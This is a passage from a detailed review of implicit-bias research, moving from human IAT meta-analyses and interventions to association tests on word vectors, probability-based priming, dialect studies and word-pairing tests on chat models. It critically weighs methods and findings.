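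The older studies were also much too small. The median sample was 40 people, which gives a reasonable chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least .43. If the true correlation is .14, as Oswald and colleagues estimated, a study with 40 people has a 14 per cent chance of detecting it. Kurdi and colleagues say many of the studies should never have been run.

Neither team was neutral. Kurdi's co-authors included Greenwald and Banaji, who have done more than anyone to promote the IAT. Oswald, Mitchell and Tetlock disclosed that they were consultants for a firm that provides services related to using social science in law. Yet the test's defenders found a lower average correlation than its critics did. By 2018 the two sides disagreed more about what the correlation means than about its size.

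### What a correlation of .10 is worth

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied to Oswald's team that small effects can matter a great deal to society if they affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. Suppose, with invented figures, that reaching the top of a company takes five promotions, and that bias lowers a woman's chance of each from 50 to 48 per cent. Her chance of getting all five falls from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent, so nearly a fifth fewer women reach the top.

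The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the bias causes the lost promotions. Replication Index points out that a correlation between IAT scores and behaviour does not establish this, since both might, for example, reflect a prejudice the person holds openly. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses agree that the test is a poor predictor, and that the social significance of the small effects is unknown.

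The correlation measures whether people with higher IAT scores discriminate more than people with lower ones. Neither it nor the arithmetic shows how much discrimination there is. If every manager in a company marked down Black applicants by the same amount, there would be no correlation between their IAT scores and their decisions. Someone who wants to use the test to pick out biased managers needs the correlation to be strong, and one of .10 is close to useless for that purpose.

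### The behaviour that should have been easiest to predict

Oswald and colleagues found that the IAT correlated only .07 with behaviour that people can't easily control, such as posture and tone of voice, and the true correlation could well be zero. Yet Fazio's MODE model predicts that automatic attitudes should show most clearly in this kind of behaviour.

Kurdi and colleagues found that IAT scores predicted controllable and uncontrollable behaviour about equally well. Questionnaires, as expected, did better when people had more control over their behaviour, with a predicted correlation of .01 when they had little control and .16 when they had a lot. Greenwald and Lai regard the lack of this pattern for implicit measures as a problem for the MODE model, and note that Cameron and colleagues did not find it for priming either.

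Fazio's model can reasonably be defended on the grounds that motivation matters as well as opportunity, and the results of his own 1995 research had depended on motivation. Coders could guess from a published article how much control participants had, but many of the studies had not measured how much participants wanted to avoid prejudice. Oswald and colleagues decided that they could not code either factor reliably. The meta-analyses do count against the simpler idea, popular in accounts of implicit bias, that hidden attitudes show mainly in body language.

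### Changing the score

If an association causes biased behaviour, weakening the association should reduce the behaviour. Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers had tried to change scores on implicit measures. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study has compared directly. For example, if separate studies test procedures A and B against doing nothing, the difference between their results estimates how A compares with B.

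Giving people a goal, such as responding without prejudice, reduced bias scores the most, by 0.29 standard deviations. Procedures that directly weakened associations lowered scores by 0.23. Putting people in a good or bad mood had no reliable effect. The true effects may be smaller, because studies with non-significant results seemed to be missing. Some of the goal effects may also reflect faking, since one study in this category told Germans to fake a pro-Turkish score.

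The procedures barely changed behaviour. Those that weakened associations directly changed it by 0.10 standard deviations, which Forscher and colleagues call trivial. Threatening people changed their behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but hardly affected their implicit scores. In the 63 samples with enough data, they found no evidence that changing the scores changed behaviour.

This finding is weaker evidence against a causal link than it sounds. Such an indirect effect is roughly the procedure's effect on the score multiplied by the score's relation to behaviour. A change of 0.23 standard deviations equals a correlation of about .11, and implicit scores correlated .09 with behaviour in these studies. The product is about .01, which would be very hard to detect even if the link were real. The finding is still good evidence that these procedures are not a promising way to reduce discrimination.

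Most of the changes in scores probably don't last either. The meta-analysis had only 38 samples of people followed over time. In experiments with 6,321 participants, Lai and colleagues tested eight brief procedures that had reduced racial bias on implicit measures, and none of the effects remained after one to a few days. These results support Fazio's earlier doubt that a few minutes of film could change an attitude.

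Longer experience may have a greater effect. Shook and Fazio studied White first-year students who had been randomly assigned a roommate by their university. After one semester, those with a Black roommate showed less implicit preference for White people. In another study, married people saw photographs of their spouse paired with positive things, or with neutral things in the control group, during 13 short sessions over six weeks. The resulting change in their implicit scores lasted at least two weeks after the final session. There are too few such studies to support much confidence.

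### Predicting one's own score

In 2014, Hahn and colleagues tested whether the IAT detects unconscious attitudes by asking participants to predict their own results. They first learned how the test works and practised on two unrelated IATs. They then predicted their scores on five others, which compared Black, Latino and Asian people with White people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. The predictions were accurate enough for Hahn and colleagues to conclude that people have some conscious access to the associations the test measures.

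Greenwald and Lai reply that people might predict their scores without being aware of their associations. For example, a woman whose friends are all White could infer that she will probably favour White faces, just as an acquaintance could. This seems a fair objection to the claim that people perceive their associations directly, but it also greatly weakens the idea that the test reveals something its takers would never have suspected.

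Correlations with questionnaires also suggest that implicit measures do not detect mainly unconscious attitudes. If they did, their scores should often be unrelated to what people say about themselves. The average correlation is positive in every meta-analysis that Greenwald and Lai review, though it is often only .1 or .2. A weak correlation cannot show that people are unaware of their attitudes, because measurement error and the wish to look good would also weaken it.

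Greenwald and Banaji themselves stopped equating "implicit" with "unconscious" in 2017. Hahn and Gawronski later found that asking people to predict their IAT scores can make them more willing to admit bias, which may be more useful than the scores.

### People or places

Scores that are unstable for individuals can still be very stable for groups. Payne, who devised the affect misattribution procedure, based the "bias of crowds" proposal on this in 2017, with Vuletich and Lundberg. They argued that "most of the systematic variance in implicit bias is situational". By "situation" they meant anything from the race of the experimenter to when and where a person lives. As evidence, they showed that the average racial IAT score of White people in each US state had stayed much the same relative to other states over ten years.

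Several critics replied that Payne and his colleagues had underestimated the evidence for stable differences between individuals. The state averages do not settle the matter, because averaging removes random error whether the stable part comes from individuals or from the places they live. An imprecise blood pressure monitor may give one patient a different reading every time, while the average for ten thousand patients hardly changes, even though blood pressure is a property of each patient.

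About 80 per cent of the variation in IAT scores is systematic within one sitting, and about 50 per cent carries over to another. By this rough estimate, the immediate situation can explain at most the difference, 30 per cent, and probably less, because two race IATs agree poorly even in the same session. Replication Index also cites studies over several years in which the reliable part of people's scores was highly stable.

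But the lasting 50 per cent could come from people's stable situations rather than from anything peculiar to them. If a man has lived in the same town for forty years, Payne and his colleagues would count the town's influence on his score as situational. His score would be the same whether its stable part came from him or from the town. To find out which, researchers would have to follow people who move, or measure what in a place raises or lowers its residents' scores. Greenwald and Lai note that Payne's team had not yet developed a way to identify these situational influences.

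Nosek and Hansen had tested a related idea in 2008, with more than 100,000 people and 95 topics. If the IAT picks up what people know about the opinions around them, their beliefs about what "most people" think should predict their scores. Those beliefs did not predict the scores, but people's own stated attitudes did. This counts against the strongest version of Olson and Fazio's claim about extrapersonal associations. It is less of a problem for Payne, since a place can influence people who misjudge what their neighbours think.

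The dispute is still open, but opinion has moved toward explaining implicit bias by the environment. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, say that increasing evidence supports the view that implicit bias comes from learning which things tend to occur together. On this view, someone who often hears a group mentioned alongside crime will link the two, whatever she believes about the group. Part of their evidence is that programs develop associations much like those in human IAT results when they learn word meanings only from which words appear together in text. This shows that such associations can be learned from text alone, but not how much of any one person's score comes from that kind of learning, or why two people who grew up in the same street score differently.

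## Association tests on word vectors and next-word probabilities, 2017-2024

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, is the best-known evidence that a program can pick up human-like associations from text alone. They adapted the IAT to word vectors, the lists of numbers that many language programs then used to represent words. Others extended their test to whole sentences, checked whether its scores predicted unfair behaviour in working software, and tried using a model's word probabilities in place of response times. Researchers now rarely use most of these methods. Those who study chatbots usually give the model a task in words and analyse its answers.

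### Words as lists of numbers

A program calculates a word's vector from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "tulip" should be close to "daffodil" even if the two seldom appear in the same sentence. Caliskan and colleagues used vectors from a program called GloVe, which had processed 840 billion words of web text and produced a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million different words.

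The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose each word had two numbers instead of 300, with "tulip" at (4, 3), "happy" at (3, 4) and "wasp" at (4, −3). All three vectors have a length of 5. The cosine for "tulip" and "happy" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and for "wasp" and "happy" it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

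### The Word Embedding Association Test

In the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), cosine similarity takes the place of response time. The test uses the same kinds of word lists as the IAT: two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a target word w is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant ones:

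s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size, d, compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean s for X − mean s for Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

The figures below are invented.

| Target word | Mean cosine, pleasant words | Mean cosine, unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| rose | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
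| ant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.18, so d is about 1.7. The p-value is the fraction of all possible equal groupings of the target words that give a difference at least as large. There are only six ways to assign two of the four words to the flower group and two to the insect group, and the real grouping gives the largest difference, so p is 1 in 6. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, there are about 126 trillion ways, so p can be very small.

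Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published IATs. The human effect sizes below come from those earlier studies.

| Association tested | People (IAT) | Word vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments/weapons with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American/African American names with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
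| Male/female names with career/family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths/arts with male/female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science/arts with male/female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental/physical illness with temporary/permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young/old people's names with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not on the same scale, so they do not show that the vectors link women with family more strongly than people do. The human figures describe how response times vary among people, whereas the WEAT figures describe how associations vary among words. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) write that using the WEAT is roughly like measuring the average association of everybody who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differed. They also note that a WEAT effect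 size cannot exceed 2. The IAT's D score has a similar limit.

Like IAT scores, WEAT scores are relative. If all four words in the example were 0.5 closer to the pleasant words, every s would rise by 0.5 and d would stay the same, even though "wasp" would now be closer to "pleasant" than to "unpleasant". So the result for age does not show that old people's names are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones.

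Caliskan and colleagues found every association they looked for and suggested that all implicit human biases may be reflected in the statistics of language, which goes well beyond what their eight tests showed. They tested only associations that psychologists had already found in people, so their method could not reveal associations found only in people or only in text. They also proposed that anyone explaining how prejudice passes from one generation to the next should first check whether learning the language would be enough to pass it on. This is a sensible check, though people learn from much besides text.

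Another of their results makes it hard to call these associations attitudes. They measured how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations were associated with female words, and found a correlation of .90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The same process that put African American names nearer to unpleasant words had also produced something close to a fact about employment. In Olson and Fazio's terms, personal evaluations cannot be separated from extrapersonal associations in a vector, because the text used to train it mixes what writers believe with what they report or quote.

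### From words to sentences

GloVe gives each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. From 2018, newer programs calculated vectors that depend on the context, so that "bank" has a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested such programs by putting the words from the WEAT lists into sentences with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie", and running the same calculation on a vector for each sentence. They tried seven programs, including BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in blanks in text, and a simple program that averaged GloVe vectors.

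With averaged GloVe vectors, the effect size was 1.56 for flowers and insects, 0.52 for European American and African American names, and 1.74 for gender and careers. With BERT, the figures were 0.62, 0.05 and 0.08, and only the first was statistically significant. May and colleagues warned against concluding that BERT is far less biased, because nobody had tried to remove bias from the models they tested, which had all learned from ordinary text. They argued that the test can detect bias but cannot rule it out.

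Some results were also inconsistent. The maths and science tests use similar lists and should give similar results, but BERT's p-values were .00001 for maths and .14 for science. The pattern was reversed for OpenAI's first GPT model, with .89 for maths and .0001 for science. Either the supposedly empty sentences carried some meaning, or cosine similarity is a poor measure of closeness in these newer models. In both cases, a result for one list of names is weak evidence about another.

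May and colleagues also tested a bias that is hard to express in single words. In an earlier experiment, people rated women who had clearly succeeded in male-dominated jobs as less likable than equally successful men, and rated women as less competent than men when their success was in doubt. The sentence version of the test compared statements that a named man or woman "is an engineer with superior technical skills" with statements that the engineer is likable. The sentences about engineers gave no significant results after correction for the large number of tests.

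### Scores and applications

A program's vectors matter to most people only if they affect what the program does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that researchers working to remove bias from vectors assumed such an effect, and said they knew of nobody who had tested it.

One study compared WEAT scores with errors in two applications. The first identifies whom a pronoun refers to. In a typical test sentence, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" is overwhelmed with clients. A program is biased if it identifies the physician more reliably when the pronoun is "he". The second application detects hate speech, and is biased if it does so more accurately when the targets are men than when they are women.

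The researchers needed many sets of vectors to calculate a correlation, so they made hundreds with more or less bias. They did this by removing some sentences from the training text, or by moving vectors such as those for "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. For each set, they measured the WEAT score, built the application and measured its bias.

For English pronouns, the researchers found a moderate positive correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the application when the vectors came from word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, they found no overall correlation. Changing the vectors after training produced a positive correlation for one kind of error, while changing the training text produced a negative one. In Spanish, where they also studied hostility to migrants, they found no reliable positive correlation. They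 advised developers to stop using WEAT to judge whether a program is fair and to test the application itself.

This resembles Forscher and colleagues' result with people, whose behaviour barely changed when their implicit scores did, and the likely explanations are similar. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures being compared often captured different biases. A WEAT on maths and the arts has no obvious bearing on whether a program allows for a physician being a woman, just as a woman's general attitude to contraception is a poor predictor of whether she takes the pill. They therefore took the words for each WEAT from the data used to test the application. They found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, and little or none with others.

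This improvement has a drawback. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a different bias score for language models, which had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers calculated both from the same data. When the score was calculated from another standard set of sentences about gender and jobs, the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). If a score works only with the application's own test data, a developer who has that data may as well test the application directly.

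The formula also has problems, because its result depends on how common the words are and on which ones the researcher chooses. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a mathematical proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. A score can also change while the program's behaviour stays the same, which *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) treats as an already familiar reason not to rely on such scores.

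### Predicting how fast people sort

Vector scores might still describe people even if they are a poor guide to software. Caliskan and colleagues had compared only the overall pattern of results. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues used data from 802,070 people in Britain and the United States to try to predict how quickly people sorted individual words in the gender-career IAT.

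The researchers tested 675 variants of 25 models. The simplest counted how often words occur together, others were similar to word2vec, and the most complex were large language models from Meta and Mistral. For the large models, they used distances between word vectors rather than word probabilities. They expected people to respond faster when a model placed two words, such as "Rebecca" and "family", closer together.

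The average absolute correlation with response time was .46 for large language models and about .2 for each of the simpler families. The largest was .66, from a version of Llama 2. But for the large models and GloVe, the correlation was consistently in the wrong direction, meaning people tended to respond faster when the model placed the words further apart.

Porshnev and colleagues considered whether training to reduce bias had reversed the relation in the large models, but GloVe had no such training. A more plausible explanation is that the test mixes first names with ordinary nouns. People sort names faster than nouns, and the large models' distances also differ sharply between the two. A model could therefore predict response times quite well by separating names from nouns, without associating women with family at all.

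The simpler models did better on this point, since most of their correlations went in the expected direction. When the researchers measured how much each model improved a prediction based on word length, word frequency and country, nine of the ten best were word2vec models. Several were trained on only 200 million words of British television subtitles. This supports the idea that ordinary language contains the associations the IAT detects, but the evidence is weaker than one might assume from the number of participants. With hundreds of thousands of people, the average response times are very precise, but everyone sorted the same short list of words. The best of 675 variants will also look good partly by luck.

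### Probability in place of response time

Timing a language model would be pointless, because the computer takes about as long to process a likely word as an unlikely one. The probability of the word is a better substitute. Researchers usually convert it into surprisal, which is measured in bits and is higher for less probable words:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word given the context)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4. Substituting surprisal for response time has some support from reading studies, in which people spend longer on words that have a high surprisal in a language model.

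Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, ran experiments like Meyer and Schvaneveldt's on BERT. They gave it a sentence with a blank, such as "I want to become a ___", and put either a related word ("airplane") or an unrelated one ("table") in front of it. They measured priming as the surprisal of the target word, "pilot", after the unrelated word minus its surprisal after the related one. BERT can also use the words after the blank, so this is not strictly a test of next-word probability.

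One study of BERT used 2,112 combinations of a target word, a related prime and an unrelated prime, which psychologists had already tested on people. It placed each target in eleven sentences that ranged from vague to highly predictable. In vague sentences, related primes made the target more probable, just as they speed up people's responses. The effect shrank as the sentences became more informative, and it often reversed in the most predictable ones. In a sentence about a young artist who spent many hours a day on something, the larger version of BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the unrelated word "champagne", but only 0.10 after "drawing", which had replaced "painting" as the best word for the blank. The surprisal of "painting" was 0.34 bits after "champagne" and 3.32 bits after "drawing", and subtracting the second from the first gives a priming score of −2.98.

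Next-word probabilities can therefore be misleading as a measure of attitudes. A low probability for "pleasant" after the name of a group may mean only that another word fit better after that name. Misra and colleagues also found especially strong priming between opposites, such as "deep" and "shallow". A model could therefore give "hateful" a higher probability after "love" because the two ideas often appear together, even though one is positive and the other negative.

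### An evaluative priming score for a model

The same arithmetic can produce a counterpart of Fazio's priming score. A researcher puts a prime before a neutral phrase, such as "The next word is", and records the log-probabilities of good and bad words. She repeats this with a prime that has no strong value, such as "object", as a baseline. Facilitation is a word's log-probability after the prime minus its baseline log-probability. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, with their base-2 logarithms in brackets.

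| Next word | After "object" | After "cockroach" | After "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disgusting" | 1/1,024 (−10) | 1/256 (−8) | 1/4,096 (−12) |
| "appealing" | 1/512 (−9) | 1/2,048 (−11) | 1/256 (−8) |

For "cockroach", facilitation is −8 − (−10) = 2 on the bad word and −11 − (−9) = −2 on the good one. Subtracting the bad-word value from the good-word value gives a score of −4 bits, which means the prime made "appealing" 2⁴ = 16 times less likely relative to "disgusting". For "puppy", facilitation is −2 on the bad word and 1 on the good one, which gives a score of 3. A real test would average over many words and several neutral phrases.

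The table looks much like the one for human response times, but the model has no competing task. It calculates the probability of every possible next word, and the prime is part of the text it is supposed to use. This rules out response competition, the tendency to press the wrong key, which probably accounts for much of the human effect.

The model is also under no time pressure. In people, time pressure leaves little opportunity to correct an automatic reaction, but a model performs the same calculation however long the researcher waits. If training has made insulting words less probable, the measured probabilities already include that change. The score measures how strongly a model associates a word with good or bad words in a particular context, but that association is not automatic in Fazio's sense.

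### The same message in two dialects

Linguists devised the matched-guise experiment, in which listeners hear the same speaker use two languages or dialects and rate what they take to be two different people. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the models' word probabilities.

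The researchers used about 2,000 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, and a Standard American English version of each. In African American English, for example, "he be working" can mean that he usually works. The researchers inserted each text into prompts about what a person who says such things tends to be like, without mentioning race. They then compared the probabilities of adjectives that psychologists have used since 1933 to record stereotypes of Black Americans. An adjective's score was the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the African American English text to its probability after the Standard American English text, averaged over texts and prompts.

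The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American English included "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". Overall, the associations were more negative than any stereotypes of Black Americans that psychologists had recorded in people, including those from 1933. When the prompts named Black people directly, the newer models produced much more positive adjectives, such as GPT-4's "intelligent" and "passionate".

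Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's words, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used Standard American English. In murder cases, where the sentence was either life imprisonment or death, they chose death for 27.7 and 22.8 per cent, respectively. No court would decide a case on one tweet, so these percentages do not estimate what would happen in practice. They do show unequal treatment alongside stereotyped association, a combination that WEAT studies had often failed to find.

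A dislike of careless or non-standard writing does not seem to explain the results, since neither texts with random errors nor texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, had the same effect. Race is harder to separate from class, because readers may also take a dialect as a sign of someone's wealth or schooling, and a model's training texts presumably reflect that.

To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. Only GPT-3.5 had been trained to produce more of the answers that human raters preferred. Its associations with Black people were much more favourable than GPT-3's when the prompt named them, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the feedback. Still, it is good evidence that a model's answers about a group can improve while its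 judgments of people who sound like members of that group do not.

### From probabilities to answers

By 2024, researchers were moving from measurements inside the model to experiments on its written answers. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) give two main reasons in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*. First, WEAT suits models with one fixed vector per word, and converting newer models' vectors into that form can distort the similarities between words. Second, models differ so much internally that their vectors are hard to compare with one another, and even harder to compare with people, but researchers can give a person and a chatbot the same task.

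One study gave language models one of the oldest tasks in psychology, which asks for the first three words that come to mind after a cue word. Three models, from Mistral, Meta and Anthropic, responded a hundred times to each of more than 12,000 cue words, to match an existing collection of human answers. After cleaning, the human data contained 116,640 different responses, while the data from Anthropic's Haiku contained only 15,275. Some of the human variety is nonsense, such as a note from someone who had pressed the wrong key, but the gap is large enough to suggest that running one model a hundred times is a poor substitute for asking a hundred people.

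## Word-pairing and decision tests on aligned chat models, 2024-2026

Researchers can also paste the IAT's word lists into a chat window. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, had eight chat models pair words with social groups and then make small decisions about members of those groups. They needed only the models' written answers, so they could test commercial models whose vectors and probabilities the companies keep private. The pairings followed stereotypes far more often than the models' answers to direct questions did. Whether the pairings reveal anything like an attitude is much less clear, and later work on how models process the words "black" and "white" has made the most striking results harder to interpret.

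### Sorting words between two names

Bai and colleagues gave each model a list of words in random order and told it to write one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word. In this example, half the words fit a stereotype of women ("wedding", "relatives") and half a stereotype of men ("office", "salary"). They took the words from published IATs, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. For each stereotype, they used three wordings of the instructions and a fourth version with synonyms. They ran each version 50 times on each of eight models, for a total of 8 × 21 × 4 × 50 = 33,600 prompts.

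The score compares the words that each name receives:

bias = (wedding words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

A score of 1 means that the answer follows the stereotype perfectly, and −1 means that the answer reverses it. If both names receive the same mix of words, the score is 0.

In one published answer, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It assigned English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry to "girl", and physics, astronomy, engineering, maths, geology, philosophy and history to "boy". Five of the seven "girl" subjects are humanities and five of the seven "boy" subjects are sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Bai and colleagues write that GPT-4 was 250 per cent more likely to associate science with boys than with girls. The correct figure is 150 per cent more,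 because "boy" received five sciences and "girl" received two.

Another example in the paper does not follow the formula. Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, and Bai and colleagues calculate 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. They divide by the number of words in each category, but the formula divides by the number of words each name received. Julia received four words, including one office word, and Ben received ten, including four wedding words, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two methods give the same result whenever each name receives half the list, as in GPT-4's answer about school subjects.

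Bai and colleagues found stereotyped pairings for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to score higher. In the first version of the test, GPT-4 averaged 0.39 and the smallest Llama 2 model 0.03. For sexual orientation, several models gave more of the pleasant words to "gay" than to "straight", the reverse of the stereotyped pairing.

GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. One benchmark, for example, describes two unemployed people, one Black and one White, and asks which of them didn't work hard enough to keep their job. In 98 per cent of such cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information. Another benchmark asks for yes-or-no decisions about people from different groups, and GPT-4 said yes for 89 per cent of White people and 91 per cent of Black people. But when it had to write "white" or "black" after each of 16 words, it wrote "white" after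 all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

### From words to decisions

For each stereotype, Bai and colleagues also wrote a decision task that was meant to look harmless. In the career version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommends who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In one of the race versions, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model recommends who should draw "painful" and who should draw "joyful". The score is the percentage of decisions that go against the disadvantaged group, so an unbiased model would score 50 per cent.

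The models averaged about 65 per cent on the first version of this test. They refused to make about a fifth of the decisions but never refused to pair words. The table gives some of GPT-4's results on the first version of each test, from Bai and colleagues' supplement.

| Stereotype | Pairing score | Stereotyped decisions |
|---|---|---|
| "Black"/"white" with unpleasant/pleasant | 1.00 | 84% |
| Black/White people's names with unpleasant/pleasant | 0.00 | 84% |
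| "Black"/"white" with weapons/harmless objects | 0.66 | 40% |
| Women/men with home/career | 0.76 | 86% |
| Women/men with humanities/science | 0.68 | 76% |
| Disabled/non-disabled with unpleasant/pleasant | 1.00 | 56% |
| Old/young with unpleasant/pleasant | 0.68 | 86% |

Each percentage comes from at most 50 decisions, so a result such as 56 per cent could easily be due to chance. In the second row, GPT-4 had no tendency to pair Black people's names with unpleasant words, but it still recommended the less prestigious job for the Black applicant. The pairing test here is about the pleasantness of words, which has little to do with the choice of job.

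The decisions are also hard to interpret because the model wrote the profiles itself. In one published answer, GPT-4 recommended that Julia lead the workshop on "home" because of her interest in home management, which it had just written into her profile. The recommendation is reasonable given that profile, and the stereotype came in when the model wrote it. Bai and colleagues had the model write new profiles each time so that the results would not depend on one particular wording. But because Julia's and Ben's profiles also differ, the test does not isolate unequal treatment. An employer who gives a model two finished applications might see a smaller effect, or a different one.

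Psychologists have found that comparing two candidates reveals bias better than judging each separately, which is why the decisions involve two people. To see how much this mattered, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write only one profile and answer yes or no. The average percentages of "yes" were:

| Person | Favourable role | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| From the disadvantaged group | 97% | 85% |
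| From the other group | 93% | 59% |

They conclude that GPT-4 makes fewer biased decisions without a comparison. That is true of favourable roles, but the averages hide some very large gaps in the unfavourable ones. GPT-4 always answered yes when asked whether a disabled person should take the unpleasant topic, and never did when asked about a non-disabled person. Some results match no familiar stereotype. For example, it answered yes 91 per cent of the time when asked whether a woman should take a science class, but only 18 per cent of the time for a man. Some comparison also remained, because each question followed a task in which GPT-4 sorted words between the two groups.

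### How well pairings predict decisions

Earlier researchers had often found that vector scores poorly predicted a program's behavior, so Bai and colleagues compared their pairing scores with both vectors and decisions. OpenAI does not release GPT-4's vectors, so they used vectors from another OpenAI model. The correlation between vector scores and pairing scores was .36 across individual prompts. It rose to .72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype, presumably because averaging removes random variation, as it does with IAT scores.

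The correlation was less consistent in a small version of Llama 3, whose vectors the researchers could read directly. The model processes text in 32 successive stages, called layers, each with its own vectors. Across stereotypes, the correlation with pairing scores was .73 in layer 13 but .30 in the last layer, where it was not statistically significant. There was mostly no reliable correlation across individual prompts.

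The pairing scores predicted GPT-4's decisions better than the vectors did. A one-point increase in the pairing score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not) by 2.68. In the fitted model, the probability of a stereotyped decision is 61 per cent at a pairing score of 0 and 81 per cent at a score of 1, an increase of about a third. The probability is well above 50 per cent even when the pairings show no bias.

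For this analysis, Bai and colleagues put the pairing task and the decision in the same prompt. They reasoned that the question was about individuals, as it is in IAT research, and that each run could stand in for one individual. However, a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Once it has written "wedding – Julia", it becomes more likely to recommend that Julia lead the wedding workshop, because that continues the pattern. The decision also involves the same names and often the same words as the pairing task, so some of the link between pairings and decisions may come from the model repeating itself.

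The published scores from the separate tests suggest that it matters a good deal whether the two tasks share a prompt. Across the 21 stereotypes in the first version of each test, GPT-4's pairing and decision scores correlate at about −.1, or about .2 without the four comparisons of ethnic groups that combined pleasant words with jobs. With both tasks in one prompt, the correlation by stereotype was .65. This comparison is rough because each decision score comes from so few answers, but it gives little reason to think that a pairing score predicts what GPT-4 will do in a separate conversation.

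Bai and colleagues defend the matched content as a way to make the comparison fair, much as Katô and Miyao did for word vectors. In the supplement, though, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision task "closely mirrors" the pairing task. They describe the correlation as primarily a sanity check and leave open whether pairing scores predict other kinds of decisions.

### What a pairing can mean

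Bai and colleagues modelled the task on the IAT, but it has no time limit and does not measure speed. A person who had to write "black" or "white" after "terrible" would see at once what the task was about and could take as long as she liked to choose a tactful answer. Bai and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to compare its scores with IAT scores, and they use "implicit" to mean measured indirectly, not unconscious. The model has to state the association explicitly, so the task is indirect only in that it does not ask whether the association is true or fair.

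The model also has to choose one of two names for every word. Given "Julia", "Ben", "wedding" and "office", the stereotype is the most obvious way to sort the list, and someone who rejects it might still use it if the task looks like a puzzle. The answer may show only that the model has the equivalent of an extrapersonal association, like the allergic man's knowledge that other people enjoy peanuts. Bai and colleagues tried to address this in the decision test by asking what people should do rather than what they usually do. This is sensible, but "Who should lead which workshop?" is still a forced choice, and the prompt gives the model little else to base the choice on.

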